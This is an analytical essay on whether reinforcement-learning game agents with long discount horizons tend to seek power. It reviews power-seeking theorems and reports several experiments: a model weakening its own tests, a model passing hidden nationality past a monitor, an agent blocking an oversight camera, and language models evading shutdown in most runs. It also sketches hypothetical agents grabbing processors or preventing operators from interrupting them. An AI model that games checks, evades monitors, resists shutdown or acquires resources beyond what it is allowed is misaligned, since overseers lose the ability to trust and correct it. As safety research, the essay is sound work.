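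Bostrom also considers an agent that discounts exponentially while expanding through space. He argues that discounting need not eventually stop the expansion. Resources gained in the distant future are worth almost nothing today, but the resources spent to acquire them then are discounted by the same factor. Whether an investment is worthwhile therefore depends on the delay between spending resources and receiving the benefit, not on the date of the investment.

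### When waiting pays

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now, or spend 3,000 steps gathering resources and then receive 3. At OpenAI Five's pace of 7.5 steps a second, the wait is 400 seconds. Gathering is better if 3γ³⁰⁰⁰ > 1, so γ must exceed about 0.99963. That is a discount horizon of about 2,730 steps, or six minutes.

| γ | Discount horizon | Present value of 3 after 3,000 steps | Better choice |
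|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 67 s | 0.007 | take 1 now |
| 0.9993 | 3 min 10 s | 0.37 | take 1 now |
| 0.9997 | 7 min 24 s | 1.22 | gather |
| 1 − 1/6300 | 14 min | 1.86 | gather |

An investment that multiplies the reward by R after D steps is worthwhile when the discount horizon exceeds roughly D/ln(R). The horizon must exceed 0.91 times the delay if the investment triples the reward, about 2.5 times the delay if it increases the reward by 50 percent, and a third of the delay if it multiplies the reward by twenty.

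Gathering needs a longer horizon to be worthwhile when it might fail. If it succeeds only half the time, its expected payoff is 1.5. With the 14-minute horizon, the present value of that payoff is 0.93, so even that horizon isn't long enough.

A longer horizon can make conflict worthwhile in the same way. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an AI system that has no built-in aversion to gaining power at people's expense. In that model, confronting people is worthwhile only if γ is above a threshold.

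### Power as the ability to achieve many goals

These calculations use one reward function at a time. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked which actions are best under most reward functions. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the best discounted return available from s, and R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent can no longer influence. The average is over many possible reward functions. The factor in front converts the total into a reward per step. A state has high power if an agent there could do well at many different goals.

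For a small example, imagine an agent at a fork. It can shut down, or it can enter a hallway that leads to two rooms, choose one and stay there. Each place has a reward between 0 and 1. As in Turner and colleagues' framework, the shutdown state keeps paying its own reward forever. After multiplying both returns by 1−γ, shutting down is worth T, the reward of the shutdown state, and continuing is worth

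(1−γ)H + γM

where H is the reward in the hallway and M is the reward in the better room. If T is 0.6, H is 0.2 and M is 0.9, the agent should continue only when γ is above 0.57. But a longer horizon can also favour shutdown. If H is 0.9 and M is 0.5, the agent should continue only when γ is below 0.75.

The table shows how often continuing is the better choice when all the rewards are chosen independently and at random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely.

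| γ | Two rooms | Nine rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 65% | 86% |
| approaching 1 | 67% | 90% |

With two rooms, the hallway has a power of 2/3 at every γ and the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, so continuing always leads to more power. A completely short-sighted agent still has no general preference for continuing. Long horizons matter more when the rooms are far away. With nine rooms and a hallway 3,000 steps long, continuing is better for 55 percent of reward functions at γ = 0.9993, 66 percent at 0.9997 and 75 percent at about 0.99984.

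### What the theorems prove

Turner and colleagues don't need to assume that rewards are random in this way. They take any assignment of rewards to states and consider every way of shuffling those rewards among the states. An action "tends to be optimal" if at least as many of the shuffled versions favour it as favour the alternative.

One theorem, which holds for every value of γ, is that if one action gives the agent a copy of all the options that another action gives, and perhaps more, the action with more options tends to be optimal. In the paper's example, going left or right leads to a pair of states that the agent can alternate between. The agent can stay in either of the states on the right, but in only one of those on the left. Going right is optimal for more reward functions, even at fairly low γ, but at γ = 0 with independent, identically distributed rewards, left and right are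 equally likely to be optimal.

The requirement for an exact copy is hard to satisfy. Rewards along the way can also matter, as in the hallway example, where no copy exists because shutdown is immediate.

The shutdown results avoid this problem by setting γ to 1 and comparing average reward over an unlimited future, so rewards along the way don't affect the comparison.

At γ = 1, optimal agents tend to go where they have more places to settle. They tend to avoid a shutdown state because it is a single place with no way out. In Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man example, the game freezes in one final configuration if a ghost catches the player at once, whereas staying alive keeps thousands of others within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

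Power changes smoothly with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more power at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues left open whether the same holds for how often an action is optimal. They only conjecture that optimal agents with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions.

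### From useful to likely

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent may not pursue something even if it would help the agent achieve its goals. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe requires the still stronger claim that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity.

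This objection is weaker for an agent trained only to win a game, which has no competing concern for others unless its reward includes one. It is stronger against counting shuffled reward functions, because designers don't pick rewards by shuffling them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards.

Other philosophers question how much the thesis predicts. Gallow finds in *Instrumental Divergence* that even randomly chosen desires bias a rational agent towards preserving those desires and making choices that leave less to chance. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends the claim that power is a convergent goal, but argues that in many situations no option clearly offers more of it. The thesis is more useful for predicting behaviour when an agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

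### Trained networks are not optimal policies

The theorems describe optimal policies in environments with a finite number of fully visible states. A trained network is rarely optimal, and it may not pursue reward, because training uses reward to adjust the network, which could end up with some other goal or with no goal in any useful sense. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Turner has made this point and that it applies to his own theorems.

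*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality. It requires only that the decision-making procedure be *retargetable*, meaning that changing its parameters can redirect it towards different outcomes. If staying active makes many more outcomes possible than shutting down does, most parameter settings favour staying active.

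Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, apply this idea to goals learned in training, starting from the set of all goals that fit the agent's behaviour there. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted the agent's behaviour equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

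Suppose the agent then meets a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on. The proof has four steps:

1. Take any goal that fits the training data and makes shutdown the best choice.
2. Swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can visit repeatedly. Neither state appeared in training, so the new goal fits the data just as well.
3. Under the new goal, the agent does better by carrying on, because it can collect the larger reward many times.
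4. If n states allow such a swap, every goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that oppose it. At least n/(n+1) of the goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

A state is suitable if the agent's discounted number of visits to it can exceed 1, so raising γ makes more states suitable. With one suitable state, the share is at least half, and with nine it is at least 90 percent.

The horizon this requires can be short. If a state is 3,000 steps away and the agent can stay there forever, it becomes suitable at a discount horizon of about 490 steps, or 65 seconds at OpenAI Five's pace. The investment example needed a horizon of 2,730 steps because its reward came only once. Krakovna and Kramar also let the agent collect the shutdown reward only once, so their set-up favours staying active from the start, whereas Turner and colleagues' shutdown state gives reward forever.

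The result depends on strong assumptions, most of which Krakovna and Kramar list. The agent must learn a goal, and training must pick that goal at random from those that fit its training. Once the agent is in the new situation, it must be unable to reach any situation from training. Rewards can't be negative, which excludes agents that receive a small penalty for every step and so may gain by stopping. The proof also applies a given γ to the learned goal, but a network that learns an unintended goal might also learn a different horizon. *The Veto Variable* concludes that the theorem replaces one idealisation with another. That seems right, though the new idealisation is closer to how training works.

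### Does a short horizon make an agent safe?

If power is worth having only for its later benefits, training an agent to care only about the present should remove its incentive to seek power. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether such training reliably produces short-sighted behaviour.

Their agent played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action, with these rewards:

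| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more at the current step but lowers the reward at the next step by 1. Cooperating therefore gives a higher discounted return only if γ is above 0.5. Krueger and colleagues trained with γ = 0, so the agent should always have defected.

With an ordinary learning algorithm, it almost always did. The team then added *population-based training*, an outer loop that trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of agents from the best 20 percent. Large populations often learned to cooperate, even though each agent still learned with γ = 0. Agents that happened to cooperate earned more over time, so the outer loop copied them.

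The outer loop's longer horizon wasn't the only cause of cooperation, because agents also cooperated when the loop selected them after every step. In another test, a Q-learning agent with γ = 0 and no outer loop still cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its last action, so it mostly saw cooperation follow cooperation, which earns 0, and defection follow defection, which earns −0.5. This correlation led it to value cooperation about as highly as defection, so it seemed to be investing even though it gave future reward no weight.

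Krueger and colleagues could largely prevent this by moving each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another agent received the benefit of its cooperation. The remedy didn't work well in their simulated news recommender, where population-based training made predictions more accurate but also changed users' interests and drove some types of user away faster.

These environments are tiny, and cooperating with oneself is harmless, but outer loops are common. For example, Agent57 learns policies with short horizons but chooses between them by undiscounted score, and OpenAI's engineers kept the changes that seemed to make OpenAI Five stronger. A low γ therefore doesn't guarantee that the whole training process is short-sighted.

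Designers can also build long-range behaviour into the rewards, as OpenAI did by rewarding OpenAI Five for gold.

### Short horizons with human foresight

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use this fact in *MONA*, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The agent learns only from the reward for its current action, equivalent to γ = 0. Part of that reward is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, so the foresight comes from the overseer instead of from the results of the agent's own experiments.

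The method targets multi-step *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets high reward through a series of actions its designers didn't want. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings.

In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, which its code could easily pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward and wrote better code.

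In the second, a language model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. In the data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, and a monitor didn't catch it. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinarily trained model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's didn't change.

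The third setting comes closest to testing the effect of the horizon itself. An agent in a small grid gets a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can get the reward for both boxes if it first pushes one in front of the camera. Blocking the camera takes extra steps early on for a reward that comes later, and without discounting it increases the total reward as long as it adds fewer than 100 steps.

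Farquhar and colleagues varied the number of steps over which the agent optimised. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, it pushed one box into the hole as intended, but with longer horizons it learned to block the camera. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, there were some horizons at which it did well without blocking the camera. This is clear evidence that a longer horizon can make tampering with oversight worthwhile, although the main experiment calculated values in a table instead of training a neural network.

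The approval must not depend on what actually happens next. In the loan task, the researchers tried basing approval on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model made from each summary. The agent learned to pass the nationality to that copy, and the hack returned.

MONA also can't prevent a hack that takes a single step, such as writing code that lists the expected answers. It removes the incentive for longer hacks, but a model may have learned to pursue them in some other way. It lowers performance because the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which at first looked like a mistake to top players. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems.

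### The missing experiment

A brief search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that trained neural networks with different discount factors or episode lengths and measured how much they gathered resources or avoided shutdown. The camera experiment is the closest match. Berner and colleagues tested longer horizons in Dota 2 with a suitable design, but they measured wins instead.

Recent studies of language models address a different question. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models solved a series of maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models found ways to continue in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. The models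 may have just been trying to finish the task, and the experiment didn't vary their training horizon. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) examines successive training checkpoints of OLMo-3, but it scores written answers, not what an agent does when it has to give something up to get resources.

To test this directly, researchers could train copies of one agent that differ only in γ, in an environment where resources yield reward only after a known delay. The formula for the investment example gives the γ at which an ideal agent would start gathering. Trained agents could easily start at a different γ, because the longer horizons that make gathering worthwhile also make value estimates noisier and harder to learn.

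## Could these agents have represented the plans that instrumental goals require?

All four agents pursued instrumental goals inside their games. Their networks were probably large enough to represent plans for those goals, although nobody has shown that OpenAI Five or AlphaStar did so. The agents could not have planned for anything outside the game, mainly because their inputs described only the game, their actions were all game commands, and training gave them no way to learn that anything else mattered. The discount horizon was only a small part of the reason.

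### Goals inside and outside the game

In Dota 2 the obvious instrumental goals are gold and control of the map, and in chess they are extra pieces. People worry about AI systems pursuing instrumental goals outside the game: more computing power, staying switched on, and control of the reward that the training software records. The two kinds are easy to confuse because similar words describe both. OpenAI Five gathered resources and tried to keep its heroes alive, but the resources were useful only in Dota 2, and a dead hero comes back after a short wait.

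OpenAI Five's rewards directly covered other instrumental goals besides gold. The reward list that Berner and colleagues published subtracts 1 when a hero dies and gives every hero 5 when the team gains the Aegis, an item that revives its holder. The basic reward for winning is also 5. Before rewards were scaled for game time, about 830 gold per hero earned as much as a win. An agent trained on this list would have reason to gather gold and avoid death even in a version of the game where neither helped it win.

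AlphaStar and AlphaZero are better examples, because neither was rewarded directly for gaining resources. StarCraft players start with a few workers and need the resources those workers harvest for every later building and unit. AlphaStar was rewarded only for winning, apart from bonuses for following human strategies. Because of those bonuses and the human games it imitated, it is hard to say how much it learned on its own. AlphaZero trained without human games or such bonuses. If it rates positions with an extra rook more highly, that must be because extra rooks affected the results of its training games.

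An agent can prefer to have more resources without planning how to use them, because a learned value is enough. Vinyals and colleagues used AlphaStar's value functions only for training, not when it played people, so anything it had learned about the value of resources had to be built into the policy that chose its actions.

One way to tell a plan from a learned value would be to close the shops halfway through a game of Dota 2, making newly collected gold almost useless. An agent that gathers gold in order to buy something should stop once it registers the closure, whereas one that has only learned to value gold would continue until further training changed its behavior.

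OpenAI's engineers saw something loosely similar when they first let OpenAI Five decide when to pay to revive a dead hero. At first it made this decision worse than the script that had made it before. With further training, it adapted its whole strategy to games in which both teams misused the option, and its overall skill fell. The engineers had to introduce the change gradually, in a growing share of training games. OpenAI Five evidently did not work out from its knowledge of the game when reviving a hero was worth the money. This is only weak evidence against planning, since a planner might also need practice with an unfamiliar option.

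Network size did not prevent these agents from representing such plans. The Sokoban agent stores its routes in a network with 1.3 million parameters, and OpenAI Five had about 120 times as many. AlphaZero and MuZero build explicit plans in their search trees, so the only doubt is whether they also represented plans for the part of the game beyond the search.

### Four conditions for a plan that leaves the game

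The sceptical argument is that a plan to gain something outside the game requires four things at once:

1. The reward that the plan eventually brings must still count in the agent's objective.
2. The agent must represent the relevant parts of the world, such as the computer it runs on or the person who can switch it off.
3. Some of its actions must affect those parts.
4. Something must link the action to the reward. Either the action paid off during training, or the agent has a model from which it can work out that it would.

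If one of these is missing, the agent can still affect the outside world, but only by accident.

| Condition | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant rewards count | for some minutes, and only until the game ends | fully, until the game ends | fully, until the game ends | fully in board games, for about 22 seconds in Atari, and only until the game ends |
| Represents the outside world | no: inputs cover the game and its training settings | no: inputs cover units and the map | no: inputs cover the board | no: inputs cover the board or the screen |
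| Actions reach outside | no: moves, attacks, spells and items | no: game commands and camera moves | no: legal moves | no: legal moves or joystick actions |
| Training or a model supplies the link | no | no | no: its model is the rules of the game | no: it learned its model from play alone |

Only the entries for distant rewards are anything other than a simple no. At OpenAI Five's final horizon of 840 seconds, a reward ten minutes away keeps 49 percent of its weight and one an hour away keeps 1.4 percent. A reward a day away has a weight of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁵, which is too small for any learning algorithm to detect. AlphaStar and AlphaZero didn't discount, but a reward delayed by a day would have come long after the game ended, so it would have counted for nothing. Schrittwieser and colleagues built the same limit into MuZero's model. During training, they treated the end of a game as a state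 the game never leaves, so that the predicted value stays the same however far the search continues.

A short horizon rules out less than these figures suggest, because some outside goals would bring reward almost immediately. An agent that could raise its own recorded reward would benefit at the next step, and even γ = 0.998 gives that step nearly full weight. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* notes, citing experiments by Krueger and colleagues, that even a discount factor of 0 does not remove every incentive for far-sighted behaviour.

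The evidence on what the agents could represent is much clearer, because the developers published the agents' inputs. Berner and colleagues list everything that OpenAI Five observed, from the positions of 189 units to the time until the next nightfall. The closest thing to information about the outside world is a few numbers describing how that training game was set up, such as the settings of the item-buying script and the lanes assigned to the heroes. The list doesn't include the reward that OpenAI Five was trained to increase.

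MuZero's hidden states could in principle hold anything that helps predict rewards, values and moves. In Atari, MuZero computes them from the last 32 screens and 32 actions, so they could include a fact about the hardware only if that fact left some trace in those screens or actions.

Computing speed affected how these agents played. In its matches against people, AlphaStar reacted about 110 milliseconds late because of network delays and its own computation time. Vinyals and colleagues did not include this delay in training. Faster hardware might have helped AlphaStar a little, but its inputs included no information about hardware, and hardware made no difference in its training games.

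Having many actions to choose from did not let these agents affect anything outside their games. AlphaStar has about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step, all of them StarCraft instructions. OpenAI Five outputs numbers that other software turns into game commands, and if the agent picks an invalid target, nothing happens. A bug in that software could conceivably have let an odd sequence of commands affect the computer itself. To learn that sequence, the agent would have had to produce it by chance often enough for training to reinforce it.

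Interruptions were probably a normal part of AlphaStar's training, because its practice games ran on preemptible processors, which the data centre can take back at short notice. As far as the published inputs and actions show, AlphaStar could neither foresee an interruption nor do anything about it. Its failure to resist being switched off is therefore not evidence of how an agent with the same objective would behave if it could foresee and resist interruptions.

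### Adding to OpenAI Five one step at a time

Because these agents lacked several conditions at once, their record can't show what each condition contributes. To separate them, suppose OpenAI had changed one thing about OpenAI Five at a time, starting with the discount factor.

If γ were set to 1 and nothing else changed, the value estimates would become noisier, and the agent might invest more in the late game. It might also start to stall. A win would be worth 5 whenever it came, so a team that was far ahead could put off the win and collect more gold first. If each hero out-earned the enemy by 300 gold a minute from minute 40, ten more minutes would bring about 1.8 points, even after the scaling for game time. Leaving the other rewards aside, that would justify an 18 percent risk of losing a game the team could have won at once. Under the 14-minute horizon, the same delay would cut the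 value of the win by about 2.6 points, so the agent would do better to win immediately. A longer horizon can thus make an agent gather more than it needs, but the resource it gathers is still in-game gold.

The agent could be given an input for the number of processors it is running on. Berner and colleagues describe adding inputs partway through training. They set the new connections to zero, so that the agent played exactly as before, and training strengthened a connection only if the input proved useful. If extra processors shortened the agent's reaction time, which is normally between 167 and 267 milliseconds, the agent would win more fights, and its value function would come to predict a better chance of winning when there were more processors. The agent would then represent a fact about the world outside the game, but it would have no way to change the number of processors.

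If the agent had an action that requested more processors, ordinary training could teach it to gain computing power. It would try the request occasionally, win more often afterwards, and so make the request more often. The agent would need no plan and no understanding of what a processor is. Training could also fail to teach this behavior. OpenAI's engineers found that an agent sometimes quickly learned never to use a new action, and so never discovered the few situations in which it helped.

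At this point the discount factor starts to matter for an outside goal. Suppose that making the request loses the agent 0.5 points' worth of gold and raises its chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent. A win is worth 5 points and a loss −5, so the request is worth 1 point before discounting. If the game will end in 30 minutes, a 14-minute horizon reduces this benefit to 0.12 points, and the request isn't worth making for the win alone. It becomes worthwhile once the horizon exceeds about 43 minutes. A much shorter horizon is enough if faster reactions also bring kills and gold within the next minute or two.

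An agent could be given a warning that its operators are about to end the game, and an action that stops them. If an interrupted game earns no further reward, whether the agent benefits from stopping them depends on its chance of winning. Eighteen minutes into its first game against OG, OpenAI Five estimated that chance at 95 percent. With γ = 1 and ignoring the smaller rewards, playing on was worth 4.5 points, so the agent would have had reason to prevent the interruption. When the audience gave it a bad line-up in 2018, its chance was 2.9 percent and playing on was worth −4.7 points, so it would have done better to let the operators end the game.

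Two theorems that Thornley discusses show that, under fairly mild conditions, an agent will rarely be indifferent about when someone shuts it down. If it were indifferent, any small improvement to the longer course of events would make it prefer to be shut down later. During a game, OpenAI Five would be indifferent only if its chance of winning were 50 percent. Between games, it would have no preference about when it is shut down, because nothing that happens later counts toward its return.

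To resist a shutdown, the agent would also have to learn what the warning means. OpenAI Five learned from its own games, so the engineers would have to interrupt many of them before its value function predicted less reward after the warning. An agent with broad knowledge of the world could infer that consequence the first time it read the warning.

The agent would gain a reason to save processors for tomorrow, or to object to being switched off overnight, only if rewards counted across games.

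The lack of inputs, actions and training was therefore what ruled out most outside goals. The end of the episode would also have ruled out goals that pay off only after the game. A longer horizon alone would have changed little beyond how OpenAI Five played Dota 2. If an agent has the necessary inputs, actions and training, the horizon can determine whether it makes the request.

### What these agents suggest about more general ones

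The philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats planning and awareness of the wider world as separate properties in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). A system engages in "agentic planning" if it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has "strategic awareness" if those models are good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real world. Carlsmith's test for strategic awareness is whether the system could answer certain questions about as well as a person, such as what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off.

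AlphaZero and MuZero count as agentic planners by this standard. Carlsmith leaves open whether AlphaStar does, because it carries out complex strategies over long periods but may not represent their long-term consequences. The same doubt applies to OpenAI Five, which isn't among the examples. AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, lacks strategic awareness because its models cover only the Go board. That judgment extends easily to all four agents here and matches the second row of the table.

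Carlsmith's criteria for a planner are weaker than those in the sceptical argument. A planner's objectives needn't be long-term, and a system that can only answer questions may still qualify. This makes sense for a definition meant to identify systems worth worrying about, since people can extend a system's reach after building it. AlphaZero can therefore clearly qualify as a planner and still pose none of the dangers under discussion.

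Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) put more weight on the planning horizon in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*. They are concerned about reinforcement learning agents that plan over long horizons far more effectively than people do. If people train such an agent to maximise its reward and may withhold that reward, it has a strong incentive to remove them from the process when it gets the chance. They think tests are unlikely to expose this tendency in a sufficiently capable system, so they propose that developers should not be allowed to build one.

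In an interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen set out the assumptions behind a related argument about advanced agents. The agent must be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about what is going on around it, and it must seek out information when the benefit justifies what it gives up. It must not be able to rule out that interfering with the source of its reward would bring high reward, and it must be able to test this without giving up too much. Taking control must also be possible.

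The game agents don't meet the assumption that an agent can form hypotheses about where its reward comes from. AlphaStar was trained to win a long game without discounting, so it fits part of Cohen's description of a long-horizon learner, but it couldn't form such hypotheses. Cohen also says that the definition of a long-term planning agent doesn't by itself imply harm. The danger depends on how capable the agent is, so AlphaStar's behaviour is not evidence for or against the argument.

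In Cohen's own proposal for a safer design, Boxed Myopic AI, the agent works with a person in a sealed room and is trained to maximise only the reward from the current episode. When the person presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens. The agent may fully understand how its advice will affect the world outside, but those effects cannot increase its reward because they come after the episode has ended. OpenAI Five had a similar cut-off at the end of each match, but it also lacked that understanding. Cohen's design would have to work even with an agent that has it, which is a much harder test. Cohen acknowledges that the delay would make such an agent inconvenient for many uses.

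Another argument is that goals can outgrow the setting in which they formed. Humans evolved in small groups and were not selected to care about events centuries away, yet some people now try to influence the whole world and the distant future. Likewise, an agent that always earned reward for gathering resources might keep gathering them in a larger setting. OpenAI Five did earn reward for gathering resources, but these were only a few particular numbers in Dota 2. To extend this behavior beyond the game, the agent would need a concept of resources that also applied to money or processors. An agent that had learned from text or from many different environments could have such a concept.

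### Do game results bear on the question at all?

One reason to doubt that these results extend beyond games is that games are unusually easy to practise. Berner and colleagues expect their methods to work in any contest between two teams that engineers can simulate hundreds of thousands of times in parallel. Nobody can simulate a company or an election that way. OpenAI Five's long horizon depended on an enormous supply of fresh games, so the same training might not produce foresight where experience is slow and expensive to gather. The MuZero and AlphaStar papers are more optimistic about real-world uses. Schrittwieser and colleagues point out that MuZero needs no simulator to plan, but it still learned from billions of frames of play.

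A further objection is that long plans are worth less in the real world, because small surprises soon make distant events unpredictable. Beyond some point, even a far better forecaster would do little better than a simple rule of thumb. This is a good reason to doubt that an agent could plan a company's next ten years move by move, but it gives less reason to doubt that an agent would gather money or computing power, which are especially useful when nobody knows what will happen next. For example, having more gold would help OpenAI Five in a fight at minute 30 even if it hadn't foreseen that fight.

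The sceptics are right that winning at Dota 2 or Go is no evidence of a tendency to seek power outside the game. The results do show that reinforcement learning can produce behaviour whose benefits come many minutes later, without a designed planner and sometimes without any reward before the end. This removes one possible reason for confidence that such training won't lead to power-seeking, which is that it could never produce sufficiently far-sighted behaviour.

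Training one network on many games would broaden what it can represent, but it wouldn't necessarily learn anything about its own hardware or operators. Building agents on language models changes the conditions more directly, because the models' training text includes descriptions of data centres and off-switches. When these agents can run commands on a computer, some of their actions also have effects outside the task. They can also infer the link from written information, such as the warning in Schlatter and colleagues' shutdown experiment.

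Such an agent's foresight may not come from a long discount horizon either. *Position* (2025), which argues for regulating AI agents by the sequences of actions they take on their own, notes in discussing Cohen and colleagues that much of the reasoning ability of language-model agents comes from computation at the time of use. AlphaZero already gained much of its strength from search during play, and limiting the discount factor γ would not have limited that search.
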